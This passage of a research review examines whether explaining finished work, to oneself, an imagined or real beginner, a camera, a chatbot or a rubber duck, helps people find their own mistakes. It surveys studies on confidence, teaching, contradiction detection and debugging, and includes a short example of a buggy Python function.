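With the clearer instructions in Experiment 2, people's first ratings were about half a point lower than in Experiment 1, as one might expect if they now knew what the researchers meant by understanding. But their ratings still fell after they explained a device, by almost as much as in Experiment 1. This suggests that a change in how people read the question does not fully explain the drop, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people.

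The last column shows that rating twice accounts for a good part of the fall. In Experiment 2, people who explained nothing still lowered their ratings by 0.19, about half the 0.36 fall among people who rated a device they had explained. In Experiment 3, the share is more than two-thirds. Subtracting the fall that occurred without explaining leaves 0.17 for the explained topic in Experiment 2 and only 0.06 in Experiment 3. For topics people had not explained, the remaining falls are 0.25 and 0.27, respectively.

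Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding from this that explaining a zipper lowers confidence about helicopters more than confidence about zippers, because the pattern varied from device to device. Each person also explained only one topic, so the figures in that column rest on far fewer ratings. In Experiment 3, 119 people finished the explaining task and 145 finished the copying task, so more people may have dropped out when they had to explain. If the people who left were the less reflective ones, the effect could look larger than it is. But Meyers and colleagues point out that the effects were smaller in Experiment 3, where the group sizes were more unequal, than in Experiment 2.

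Earlier, unpublished experiments by Roeder and Nelson found much the same thing with policies. People who explained how a national flat tax might work then reported understanding less about merit pay for teachers. The results were mixed on whether ratings fell further for the policy people had explained, and the experiments had no comparison group that explained nothing.

### Whether a fall in confidence points to a gap

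Finding particular gaps cannot be the only reason people lowered their ratings, because the results did not match what that would predict. The rating for the zipper should fall after people explain it, and the rating for the helicopter should fall no further than it does for people who explain nothing.

The drop in confidence could still start with the discovery of a specific gap. A person might find that they can't say what a zipper's slider does, and reasonably infer that they would do no better explaining a helicopter. Meyers and colleagues suggest something like this, with doubt about one topic spreading to others. Alternatively, people might find the task hard and feel less knowledgeable afterward, without being able to say what they had got wrong or left out. Both accounts predict lower ratings across topics. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people what was missing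 from their explanations and check the answers.

Wilson and Marsh came closer to doing this. After explaining all five devices and rating their understanding again, their students estimated how complete and accurate each explanation had been. Ratings fell further when students thought an explanation was incomplete, especially if they thought they had left out important parts, and when it contained fewer causal links. This is some evidence that noticing particular gaps lowered the ratings, since the fall for each device was related to what the student thought of that explanation. It isn't conclusive, because the students judged their explanations after lowering their ratings, and those who already felt ignorant might have judged more harshly.

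The students' estimates of accuracy did not help predict the fall in confidence once the researchers had accounted for completeness and causal links. People seem to lose confidence more because they run out of things to say than because they think something they said was false. These two causes are hard to separate in this study because students who thought they had included the important parts also tended to think they had got them right. But if the finding holds, this kind of doubt is poorly suited to catching mistakes like the one in the 2 = 1 proof. That proof has no missing lines, and "cancel the common factor" sounds like a complete reason. An author with a fluent but wrong explanation might finish it feeling reassured, as some of the students did after explaining a flush toilet.

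A general loss of confidence can still be useful, because an author who feels less sure of everything may recheck all of their work and find a mistake. Overconfident people would probably gain more from this than cautious ones. But the author would not know where to look, and might feel just as much doubt after explaining work that is entirely correct. Suppose the author of the 2 = 1 proof rated their confidence in each of its seven lines, explained line 5 to a beginner, and then rated all seven lines again. If their confidence in every line fell by about the same amount, they would have a reason to recheck the proof, but not to start with line 5.

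## Experiments that vary who is listening

Rittle-Johnson, Saylor and Swygert (2007) pointed out in *Learning from explaining* that students in self-explanation studies usually explain to an experimenter, so some of the benefit may come from having a listener. To find out how much, researchers have compared people who explain to themselves with people who explain to a parent, a fellow student, a camera, an imagined student or a chatbot. The results conflict, and nearly all concern how much the explainer learns. They still give some idea of what a listener changes, and of when a less knowledgeable listener might help an author find a mistake.

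### What a listener might add

Lachner and colleagues describe three hypotheses about why people learn by explaining something to another person:

- The *retrieval hypothesis* is that explaining helps because people have to recall the material, which makes it easier to recall again later.
- The *generative hypothesis* is that explaining also makes people draw inferences, connect the material with what they already know and monitor their own understanding.
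- The *social presence hypothesis* is that having another person in mind adds something further, because the explainer has to work out what that person knows and adapt the explanation.

The recall, inference and social presence hypotheses could all be partly true, but they predict different results. If recall produces most of the benefit, writing down everything one remembers should help as much as explaining. If inferences matter, explaining should help more than recalling, whoever the explanation is for. Only the social presence hypothesis predicts that explaining to another person will help more than explaining to oneself.

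Recall probably matters least to someone checking a proof, since the proof is usually in front of them. The other two hypotheses are relevant to whether whoever wrote the 2 = 1 proof would question the cancelling step while working alone, or only while explaining it to a beginner.

### Children explaining to their mothers

The best evidence that a listener's presence matters comes from small children. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues showed 54 four- and five-year-olds a row of six toy bugs and asked them to pick the seventh from a set of nine. The bugs followed a pattern in both kind and color, such as a green grasshopper and two blue spiders, then the same three again. Children of this age often pay attention to only the kind or only the color.

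After each of six practice problems, the experimenter told the child the right answer. Some children then repeated the answer into a tape recorder. Others explained to themselves, also on tape, how to work it out, and the rest explained it to their mothers. The mothers had agreed to listen without helping, and the researchers excluded three children whose mothers gave hints anyway. In the final test, two problems were like the practice ones, and two others were missing the fifth bug instead of the seventh. The table shows how often children got both the kind and the color right.

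| After each practice problem, the children | Familiar problems | New kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the answer | 42% | 19% |
| Explained it to themselves | 72% | 39% |
| Explained it to their mothers | 75% | 64% |

Explaining helped on familiar problems, and it made no difference who was listening. On the new kind of problem, children who had explained to their mothers did 0.70 standard deviations better than those who had explained to themselves.

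The researchers designed the new problems to expose a rule that gives right answers for the wrong reason. In all of the practice patterns, the seventh bug is the same as the first, so a child who copies the first bug gets every practice problem right. The rule fails when the fifth bug is missing. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to hidden errors, since practice could seem to confirm a child's faulty rule. But the researchers scored the children's answers and whether their explanations mentioned the pattern, not whether any child noticed that an earlier rule was wrong.

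It is also unclear why the mothers made a difference. Children mentioned the pattern in 61% of explanations to their mothers and 43% of explanations to themselves, but with only 18 children in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The mothers also knew far more than the children, so while the result supports having a listener, it is not evidence that the listener should know less than the person explaining.

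### Explaining to an imagined student

Other experiments favor explaining to oneself. Roscoe and Chi (2008), in *Tutor learning*, had students read a text about the human eye and explain it. Lachner and colleagues report that students who explained the text to themselves learned much more than those who explained it to an imagined peer, by 1.86 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would put the average self-explainer ahead of about 97% of the other group. However, the self-explainers talked throughout their reading, while the others explained only once, at the end. The self-explainers may simply have spent more time explaining.

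Lachner and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having students write their explanations from memory after reading. In their first experiment, 147 university students who were not studying medicine read about endocarditis, an inflammation of the inner lining of the heart. Some wrote an explanation for Martina, an imaginary woman who wanted to train as a nurse and had never dealt with heart disease. Others wrote an explanation for themselves, wrote down whatever they remembered, or solved unrelated puzzles. The four groups did about equally well on the tests that followed.

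The students hardly adapted their explanations to Martina. Like the students writing for themselves, they covered about a third of the text's main concepts and added only about one example, analogy or similar addition for every 20 explanations. Telling people that their reader is a beginner evidently doesn't guarantee that they will write for one, and if they don't, imagining a novice is unlikely to expose a skipped step.

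In the second experiment, 50 trainee teachers read four texts at home for a course and used a different method after each. This time Martina was a fellow student who had not been able to enroll. On questions that asked them to apply what they had read, the trainees averaged 62% after explaining to themselves and 47% after explaining to Martina, which was no better than after only reading.

The trainees also predicted their scores more accurately after explaining to themselves. Those predictions were correct on average, whereas after writing for Martina the trainees expected to score 11 percentage points higher than they did. Neither result differed reliably from the one for reading alone, so explaining to Martina may not have made them overconfident. But it was less effective than self-explanation at showing them what they didn't know.

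Lachner and colleagues pooled these results with earlier ones, for a total of 18 experiments, and found that explaining to an imagined student had a small benefit for understanding on average (g = 0.22), compared with activities such as rereading or recalling. Speaking the explanation helped more than writing it. The researchers suggest this is because writers have a weaker sense that someone is there, or because adapting a text for a novice takes attention away from the material.

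### Knowing in advance that one will teach

Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, noticed another difference between the conflicting studies. In those that favored having a listener, such as the one with the mothers, people could expect to explain to somebody. In those that did not, such as Roscoe and Chi's, people learned that they would be teaching the material only after they had studied it. The students who wrote for Martina also learned of their task only after they had finished reading, so their results fit this pattern.

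Kobayashi also compared teaching face to face with teaching through a video or a written text. Students who expected to teach face to face and then did so scored on average 0.84 standard deviations higher than students who only studied. The advantage was 0.48 for students who expected to teach by video or in writing and then did so, and 0.23 for those who taught this way without warning. The 0.84 average comes from only four comparisons, and the 0.23 from only two.

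Kobayashi's later meta-analysis of 39 studies, *Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching* (2024), provides stronger evidence that expecting to teach matters. Teaching helped students who had studied expecting to teach (g = 0.48) but made no difference to those who had not (g = −0.02). Students who expected to teach and did so also outscored those who only expected to (g = 0.38), so preparation did not account for the whole benefit.

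This is a problem for explaining as a check, because people often decide to explain a proof or a program only after they have finished it, which puts them in much the same position as the students who had no warning. Someone who knows from the start that they will have to teach a proof to a beginner may write it more carefully, but that would prevent errors rather than reveal them. However, these students were learning new material. An author already knows the work well and may be able to find a flaw in it without learning anything that a test would measure.

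### Cameras, robots and rubber ducks

In *Improving Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Interaction as a Generative Learning Activity*, Wang, Cheng and Mayer (2023) had college students watch a lesson on how nerve cells send chemical signals to each other. The students knew they would then have to explain it to a camera, to one student or to seven students. Those who spoke to the camera did best at applying what they had learned. They also expressed more ideas, elaborated on them more, and commented more often on their own understanding. This suggests that having company is not enough on its own to help.

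The students who spoke to the camera had lower pulse rates than the other two groups, and they reported less anxiety and less difficulty than those who faced seven people. Wang and colleagues conclude that an audience in the room distracts people from making sense of the material. Kobayashi's point about expectations cannot explain this result, because all three groups knew they would be teaching. The result also conflicts with his finding that face-to-face teaching helps most, perhaps because listeners who do not interact with the speaker still cause stress but do not ask questions that would help.

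In *Robot Duck Debugging*, Parreira, Gillet and Leite (2023) tested whether a rubber duck would work better if it seemed to be listening. They recruited 101 people but analysed data from only 90 because of technical problems. Each person talked through a logic quiz and a puzzle about which items would be most useful after a crash on the moon. They spoke to "Alex", either a giant rubber duck or a humanlike robot that nodded and made sounds such as "hmm". The researchers told them that Alex had no insight into the answers.

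One version of the robot timed its responses by a simple rule about pauses and pitch in the speaker's voice, and the other used timing learned from recordings of real conversations. Neither brought any significant improvement over the duck. People answered about as many quiz questions correctly, talked about as much, and found the tasks about as demanding.

Nobody in the experiment worked in silence, so the result does not show that talking to a duck is useless. The instructions also asked people to think aloud, which earlier research had found to have almost no effect on performance, and the tasks were new problems rather than finished work. Parreira and colleagues suspect that people felt the robot did not understand them. A listener who nods at everything also responds the same way to right and wrong steps, so the speaker cannot use the nods to locate an error. The researchers suggest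 that a future robot could ask general questions.

### Repeating what one already knows

A listener's questions may matter because people who teach often do little more than recite. Researchers use the term *knowledge-telling* for repeating what one already knows without checking or extending it, as when an author only tells a beginner "next we cancel the common factor." In Roscoe and Chi's 2008 study, untrained tutors mostly summarized the text they had read. *Knowledge-building* is more useful because tutors monitor their own understanding, draw new inferences and repair misunderstandings.

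*Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* (2014) tested whether tutors recite because they don't notice gaps in their own understanding. In the study, 60 undergraduates learned about a scientific topic and then taught it to another student. Tutors who monitored their understanding more did more knowledge-building, and so did tutors whose students asked questions. But many tutors monitored themselves frequently and still mostly recited. They had more trouble responding to gaps than noticing them. Likewise, an author explaining a step may sense that it is shaky and move on without fixing it.

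### Questions from a real beginner

An earlier paper, *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring* (Roscoe and Chi, 2004), examines what happens when a tutor has a real listener. After reading about the eye for 30 minutes, ten students recorded a video lesson for someone to watch later, and seven taught another student face to face. The tutees had not read the text and had little background in the subject, so they knew less than their tutors.

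The researchers counted episodes of "sense-making", in which a tutor worked something out to resolve an apparent misconception or to satisfy their own curiosity. Tutors with a student in front of them averaged 3.7 episodes, compared with 0.4 for tutors making a video. The students directly prompted 1.4 of these by asking a question or choosing the topic. The tutors started the other 2.3 themselves, still far more than in the videos. Roscoe and Chi suggest that a student's confusion may have alerted tutors that an explanation was wrong or unclear.

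Of the experiments on listeners, this one comes closest to measuring whether people find their own mistakes by explaining to someone who knows less. But the sense-making it measured also includes pursuing one's curiosity and filling gaps. Only seven tutors had a live student, and they could also check the text.

Deep questions were more useful than other questions. Of the 240 questions the students asked about the eye, Roscoe and Chi classified 88 as deep, meaning that the question contained an inference or that answering it required one. Tutors went beyond the text in answering 41% of the deep questions and 14% of the others. They commented on their own understanding in 48% of their responses to deep questions and 21% of their responses to the others.

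Beginners can therefore ask good questions, though they can't make the tutor pursue them. One tutor explained that most of the bending of light happens in the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The student asked whether the cornea changes, and the tutor said that it stays the same. The student then asked how it could provide 70% of the eye's focusing power without changing. The tutor said that they didn't know and that the answer wasn't in the text. The question exposed a gap in the tutor's understanding, but a tutor who took the failure to answer as a sign of error would have doubted a correct claim. The cornea's curved surface bends light without changing shape.

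### Software that plays the student

Beginners don't always keep asking after a poor answer, but software can. A *teachable agent* is a program that students learn from by teaching it. Shahriar and Matsuda (2023), in *What and How You Explain Matters*, had 33 middle school students teach algebra to an agent called SimStudent. When a student showed it a step, such as dividing both sides by 2, it asked why. For about half the students, chosen at random, it then replied "Okay!" whatever they had written. For the others, it kept asking questions, up to three more, until they gave a reason that used terms such as "coefficient" or "constant".

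Students who got the extra questions gave an average of 19 knowledge-building answers, compared with 4 for the others. Part of this gap arose because the extra questions gave them more chances to produce such an answer. But they also became more likely to give one in reply to the agent's first question. Their test scores rose from 60% to 75%, while the other group's rose from 63% to 66%.

When a student rejected a step SimStudent had suggested, SimStudent also asked why the step was wrong, and students sometimes realized that the mistake was theirs. Shahriar and Matsuda give the example "Sorry, it should be subtract 2. I am wrong." Here a question from a less capable audience led the student to find a specific error. The average of 19 does not show how often this happened, because it counts both ordinary explanations and admissions of this kind that included a proper reason.

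Unlike a rubber duck or an imagined student, a student who learns can also reveal the teacher's mistakes by using what they were taught. SimStudent solves equations with rules it has generalized from its teacher's examples. Its teacher can quiz it at any time, and a wrong rule may show up as a wrong answer. Kobayashi describes related findings that tutors who watched their students take a test came to understand the material better than tutors who taught it again.

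A newer version of SimStudent uses a language model to adapt its questions to each answer. In *Beyond prior knowledge* (Shahriar, Ameen and colleagues, 2025), 23 students taught it over several days. Their average score rose from 78% to 90% on algebra concepts and from 71% to 83% on procedures. The study had no comparison group, so some of that improvement may come from practice or from taking a similar test twice. Students whose answers included more knowledge-building did better on the final tests, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores.

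This agent only plays the role of a beginner. The software first generates a model explanation, then compares the student's answer with it and asks about whatever is missing. If the answer does not match, or the comparison is inconclusive, the software stops asking questions, because the designers did not want it to sound as if it were correcting the student. This may suit a lesson, but it is poorly suited to finding errors, because the software asks further questions when an explanation is correct but incomplete and may ask none when it is wrong.

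In *Who You Explain To Matters*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of audience. Their 96 participants studied supply and demand, then explained over five rounds of conversation how it applied to the US postal service. The listener was a chatbot that played a novice, a peer or a challenger, or only acknowledged each message. The novice thanked people and asked simple follow-up questions, while the challenger looked for flaws such as vague language and questioned the reasoning. For example, if someone said that higher supply leads to lower prices, the challenger might ask why that would always happen.

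In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people put the most mental effort into explaining to the novice chatbot, but they also felt a lot of pressure. The challenger chatbot encouraged critical thinking with less pressure. The groups' test scores did not differ significantly, but with roughly 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. All the chatbots used the same language model, GPT-4o, so the experiment varied how much the listener appeared to know rather than how much it could understand.

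### Whether the listener should know less

None of these experiments both varied how much the listener knew and counted the mistakes that people found in their own finished work. Roscoe and Chi's experiment comes closest, but it compared explaining to a beginner with explaining to a video camera, not to an expert. The evidence for choosing a beginner over a colleague is therefore indirect.

Some evidence favors explaining to a well-informed colleague over a less capable listener. In a 1999 review of research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves to others, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that is reasonably well informed, has unknown views, cares about accuracy and about how people reach their conclusions, and has a legitimate reason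 to ask. Tetlock told Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not improve people's judgment.

A beginner meets some of these conditions. According to Tetlock and colleagues, people who know their audience's view and have not yet committed themselves tend to shift towards it. An author can do this with a supervisor known to like a result, but a beginner usually has no opinion about whether a proof is valid. However, beginners are not well informed, and the author may not expect them to raise a serious objection.

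## Experiments in which explaining hides a contradiction or an exception

When a listener raises no serious objection, the author alone has to judge the explanation, and people are often satisfied too easily. In several experiments, explaining made people less likely to notice a contradiction or an exception, so explaining finished work in order to check it may sometimes do harm.

### Explaining a contradiction away

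Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Hidden conflicts*, reported five studies of people who explained a contradiction and then had to detect it. Kelly and Khemlani (2021), in *Temporal explanations help resolve temporal conflicts*, describe a problem of this kind, which runs roughly as follows:

- If someone gets regular aerobic exercise, her heart grows stronger.
- One woman got regular aerobic exercise, but her heart did not grow stronger.

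If the rule has no exceptions, these statements can't both be true. When researchers ask what follows, people often suggest that the woman has a health condition that stops her heart from getting stronger. In the 2012 studies, people who had come up with such explanations were worse at recognizing that the statements were inconsistent.

The participants could spot such conflicts, since they detected comparable ones in the control conditions. In two of the studies, control groups judged which event was more surprising or gave reasons for that judgment, and they became no worse at detecting the conflict. Thinking about the statements and giving reasons for a judgment were therefore not enough to cause the problem. Another study ruled out that people were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

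Khemlani and Johnson-Laird think that explaining leads people to read the general rule as a default, which normally holds but allows exceptions. On that reading, exercise strengthens the heart unless something prevents it, so the woman no longer contradicts the rule. Her health condition provides a possibility in which all the statements are true. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto argue in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* that people look for such a possibility and judge the statements consistent if they find one.

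With everyday rules, it is often sensible to treat a counterexample as a special case. But a theorem has no unstated exceptions, so a single counterexample refutes it. A mathematician who decides that a counterexample must be a special case has changed the theorem without admitting it.

Looking for an exception can also lead to the error. Someone who sees that the false proof ends in 2 = 1 might correctly suggest that cancelling a common factor doesn't always work. That suggestion becomes useful once they ask when cancelling fails and check whether a − b is such a case. If they stop at "there must be some exception", they have explained the contradiction without finding the mistake.

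People also explain contradictions away without being asked to explain anything. *An explanatory reasoning framework for embodied agents* (Hiatt, Khemlani and Trafton, 2012) describes an earlier study by Otero and Kintsch in which adults read a short passage about superconductivity. Near the beginning, they read that superconductivity had only ever occurred in very cold materials, and in the last sentence, that it had been achieved by heating the materials considerably. Many of the readers who missed the conflict remembered only one of the two sentences, but others remembered both and explained one of them away.

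Adding detail to an explanation can also make it seem more likely, though it can't make it more likely. In *Reasoning*, Khemlani describes a problem in which someone pulls the trigger of a gun and it does not fire. People thought it more probable that a prudent person had unloaded the gun and the chamber was empty than that the chamber was empty, even though the first explanation can be true only if the second is. Similarly, an author who adds a cause to their excuse for an odd result may find the excuse more convincing when it is in fact less likely to be true.

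### Changing the rule and keeping the fact

More recent research supports the idea that people resolve contradictions by weakening general rules. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 people problems about everyday events. In one, people who are worried find it hard to concentrate, but a worried person concentrates easily. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83% changed or rejected a rule, for example by suggesting that some people cope well with worry. The other 17% rejected a fact, such as the claim that the person was worried.

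In a second experiment, 60 people received ready-made explanations of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said how they would revise what they had read. In 86% of the classifiable answers, they changed a rule or more than two statements. A third experiment replaced the general rules with statements about specific cases, and two-thirds of the revisions changed more statements than necessary. In the simplest problems, which needed only one change, people made 2.14 on average.

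Vasileiou and colleagues did not test whether people became worse at detecting the contradictions, so their results support the 2012 account of how people explain conflicts more than its claim about what they miss afterward. They also designed the problems so that people would accept the new information, whereas in real work an author might suspect that the surprising result was a mistake.

Kelly and Khemlani let people explain a surprising fact or reject it. In one of their problems, Ruthie arrived half an hour after a concert had finished, yet she attended it. Across problems like this, 50 participants chose an explanation, such as that the concert was delayed, 82% of the time. They chose a denial, such as that Ruthie did not attend, only 10% of the time. But the researchers presented Ruthie's attendance as a fact, which probably discouraged people from denying it.

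### Patterns with exceptions

Explaining can also make people miss exceptions to a pattern. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own color and a feature, such as heavy insulation, that suited either a hot or a cold climate. For some participants, climate always matched the type. For others, two vehicles broke the pattern, so they could sort every vehicle correctly only by remembering the colors.

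After each guess, participants saw the correct type. Some then explained aloud why the vehicle might be that type, while others said whatever they were thinking. When climate was a perfect guide, people who explained learned slightly faster, though the difference could have been due to chance. When there were exceptions, 52% of those who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Overall, people who explained knew the climate features better and the colors worse.

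The second experiment had 164 participants, who learned which of ten imaginary people often gave to charity. Age and personality were good predictors, in some cases with exceptions. One group explained the behavior while studying, and the comparison group expected to explain it later, so both had reason to think it could be explained. When there were exceptions, the group that explained while studying made more mistakes, especially about the exceptions. They were still making more mistakes about them in the fifth and last round, despite seeing the correct answers every time.

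Williams and colleagues conclude that asking "why?" makes people look for broad patterns and pay less attention to the details of individual cases. They designed the tasks to show this effect, and a vehicle's color gives people very little to explain. But many mistakes in real work are exceptions to a pattern that otherwise holds. Suppose a program moves a date forward a year by adding one to the year. This works for every date except February 29, which doesn't exist in the following year. If a programmer explains the method to a beginner, the explanation sounds complete, and the beginner is unlikely to ask about leap years.

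The same preference for broad patterns can help when there is a better rule to find. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo showed people eight imaginary creatures that ate either flies or crabs. Habitat predicted the diets of six creatures, while snout direction predicted all eight but was harder to notice. In both experiments, people who explained each creature's diet were more likely to discover the snout rule than people who wrote down their thoughts. In one version, the two exceptions to the habitat rule were newborns, so people could predict every diet from habitat and age. Having this rule did not clearly stop people who explained from looking for a simpler one, although the first experiment was inconclusive on this point.

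### One exception or several

Whether explaining changes a mistaken belief may depend on how much evidence contradicts it. In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, Williams, Walker and Lombrozo asked 275 adults to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The university took into account how much marks varied in each class, so a student four points above average where marks typically varied by three points would rank above one six points above average where they varied by eight. Most people would be tempted by simpler rules, such as ranking the higher mark first.

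Everyone studied five ranked pairs of students, spending 90 seconds on each pair. For some people, one pair contradicted the simpler rules, and for others, four pairs did. When four pairs contradicted them, people who explained the rankings learned more about the correct rule than people who only wrote down their thoughts. When only one pair did, explaining made no significant difference. People who only wrote down their thoughts did not learn significantly more from four contradictory pairs than from one. Explaining therefore seems to have helped people use strong evidence that they might otherwise have failed to learn from.

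This is discouraging for an author whose work contains one bad step among many good ones. But a single odd ranking is weaker evidence than a contradiction in a proof, because the university might have made a clerical error, whereas a proof that leads to 2 = 1 must contain a mistake. If the mistake produces a visible contradiction, an author who understands this has a reason to keep looking that the participants lacked.

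### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people unknowingly judged their own arguments. The first version had 237 participants and the second had 174. In the first, participants answered five short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, with answers and reasons that supposedly came from other people, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers attributed a different answer to the participant and presented the participant's real answer and reason as someone else's.

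About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. The table shows how often the others rejected their own arguments.

| | Arguments for wrong answers | Arguments for right answers | All arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 66% | 41% | 56% |
| Second experiment | 69% | 43% | 58% |

Their answers also improved. In the first experiment, the share of people who had missed the switch and answered the switched problem correctly rose from 41% to 62%.

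In the second experiment, people also had to justify answers that they knew were their own, and this did not help them notice which were wrong. They first answered each problem quickly, then gave a reason and could change the answer. On the problem that the researchers later switched, 141 people kept their quick answer and 23 changed it. They changed right answers about as often as wrong ones (13% and 17%), and the average score on the five problems was 2.9 both before and after they gave reasons.

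The comparison warrants caution. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so the analysis left out many of the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of those who remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. People judging a disguised argument also had a second answer to compare it with. If their original answer was wrong, the answer the researchers attributed to them was right. An author checking a proof rarely has the correct version beside it, so pretending that a stranger wrote the proof might help less than these figures suggest.

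Trouche and colleagues think it is often reasonable to begin a discussion with a weak argument, because the other person's objections show what needs improving. An author with no critic doesn't get those objections, so they may never produce a better argument.

### Defending an answer one never gave

A *rationalization* is an explanation that makes an answer look justified without describing what produced the answer. People can rationalize without realizing it. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers about moral principles and asked them to defend the reversed answers. Many participants did not notice, and argued coherently and in detail for the opposite of what they had said. Their arguments could not have described how they reached the reversed answers, because they had never given those answers.

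Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used the same trick with political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people stated their views, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers. Some participants only confirmed the altered answers, while others also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. The researchers found that falsely believing they had given an answer, and making up reasons for it, could lastingly change people's attitudes.

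Similarly, a mathematician who copies a plus sign as a minus and later has to explain the line might invent a reason for the minus sign and then believe it. This is only an analogy, because a political opinion, unlike the sign, can't be checked against a calculation. But the experiments show that people can explain an answer fluently without having any reasoning behind it.

### Explaining each step or making the whole fit together

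These results might be compatible with the benefits of self-explanation if saying how each step follows tends to expose gaps, while trying to make everything fit together tends to hide them. The students who explained the passage about circulation went through it sentence by sentence, and most ended with a more accurate understanding. The people in the 2012 studies had to find a story in which conflicting statements made sense. The policy experiments also fit this explanation, since explaining how a policy works lowered people's confidence more than listing reasons for it.

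The vehicle experiment does not fit so well. Its instructions asked people to explain one vehicle at a time and did not mention an overall pattern, but people looked for one anyway. The university ranking experiment also fits poorly, because the instruction to explain was the same for one anomaly as for four, but it helped only when there were four.

The material that people explain seems to matter at least as much as the instruction. Looking for general principles helps with a physics textbook because the worked examples follow them. In the vehicle task with exceptions, the pattern was misleading. A proof with one bad step resembles both, since its rules are general but the mistake may be a condition that fails in one place. None of these experiments tested both kinds of instruction on the same flawed work, so going step by step may still be safer.

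Explaining line by line might be safer partly because it brings relevant facts to mind. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 500 and 274 people, in which some individuals held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. The researchers varied how easily their questions brought the relevant knowledge to mind, and the results supported the idea that easier recall helps people keep their beliefs consistent. Spelling out the division in the 2 = 1 proof could help in this way, but an author who goes line by line may still describe only the general pattern and miss the exception.

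## What programmers report about rubber ducks, walkthroughs and code inspection

Many programmers routinely explain their code line by line. They do it informally when a program misbehaves and they can't see why, and some companies make it part of a formal review before anyone tests the program. Almost all the evidence on the informal practice is testimony. Formal reviews have produced counts of real errors, but they involve more than explaining.

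### Explaining code to a duck

The name "rubber duck debugging" comes from *The Pragmatic Programmer*, a 1999 book by Andrew Hunt and David Thomas. As a student, Thomas worked with Greg Pugh, a research assistant who put a small yellow duck on his terminal while he coded. But the book advises explaining the problem to a person, who watches the screen and nods. In *Does talking to a rubber duck improve programmer performance when debugging?*, a programmer who posts as combinatorics quotes the book's reason, which is that people explaining a program have to state things they take for granted when they read it alone.

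In the University of Sydney's *Stuck on a problem?* (2025), computer science lecturer Elliot Varoy describes a method he often brings up with beginners, in which the programmer tells a rubber duck what the code should do, then goes through it line by line. The University of Vermont advises programmers to avoid jargon and treat the duck as an intelligent five-year-old. Varoy thinks a duck has one advantage over a colleague, who may miss a mistake by making assumptions about what the programmer has already tried.

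Suppose a programmer writes this Python function to return the warmest temperature in a list:

```
1  def warmest(temperatures):
2      best = 0
3      for t in temperatures:
4          if t > best:
5              best = t
6      return best
```

For temperatures of 3, 8 and 5 degrees, the code correctly returns 8. For −4, −2 and −9, it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

The programmer starts by telling the duck what the function should do: "It goes through the temperatures and keeps the warmest one so far in 'best'." The programmer then explains line 2: "Before the loop, I set the warmest one so far to zero." The programmer may now notice that the function hasn't looked at any temperatures yet, so zero can't be the warmest of them. Since no negative number is greater than zero, line 5 never runs in January. Starting with the first temperature in the list instead of zero fixes the problem.

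A programmer who says only "I set 'best' to zero" could easily miss the mistake, because that is what line 2 does. To find it, they have to compare what the line does with what it is for. Even the corrected function fails if the list is empty, because there is no first temperature. None of its lines deals with that case, so explaining them one by one may not lead the programmer to think of it.

### What programmers say it does for them

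For *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2025) interviewed 27 professional developers about working out why software behaves unexpectedly. They list six who emphasized how effective rubber ducking is, and quote a seventh at length. That developer had a professor who made students explain their problem to a teddy bear on a filing cabinet before asking for help. The developer thinks it works because they have to organize their thoughts when preparing to explain the problem to someone "as if they have no idea what I'm talking about".

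One of the six writes draft emails to imaginary developers. Three interviewees preferred talking to real people, but they too found that putting the problem into words often gave them the insight they needed.

Most of the 27 had more than a decade of experience, so their opinions deserve some weight. But the interviewer asked about troubleshooting strategies in general, not about rubber ducks, so the other 20 may include people who tried the technique and gave up on it.

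The developers were also talking about problems they already knew they had. A programmer who sees a temperature of 0 for a freezing week knows there is a mistake to find, whereas one who has tested the function only on summer temperatures has no reason to suspect a mistake. The interviews suggest that explaining helps people locate a known problem, but provide much less evidence that it makes people suspect code that seems to work.

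### Remembered successes

Starr and Storey relied on what developers remembered and did not watch them work. Suppose a programmer explains 40 bugs to a duck and finds the cause of 10 while explaining them. If the programmer later remembers 8 of the 10 successes and 4 of the 30 failures, the duck will seem to have worked two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is a quarter.

Even the true figure would not show that explaining helped, because the programmer might have found some of those bugs anyway. Several of the developers said they ask a colleague for help only after they have run out of things to try. By then they have ruled out many possible causes, so what looks like a benefit of explaining may come from that earlier work.

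Taking a break may also account for some of the benefit. Several developers said breaks helped them get unstuck, and one thought of a useful check in the shower the morning after a frustrating session. The first reason the University of Vermont gives for why ducks work is that programmers step outside their code for a while, which they could also do by going for a walk.

Watching people debug avoids some of the problems of relying on their memory. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed seven developers and analysed recordings of five others who stream their work online. They note that developers in earlier interviews described their debugging as scientific, with hypotheses and tests, but the observed developers' explanations were often too vague to test.

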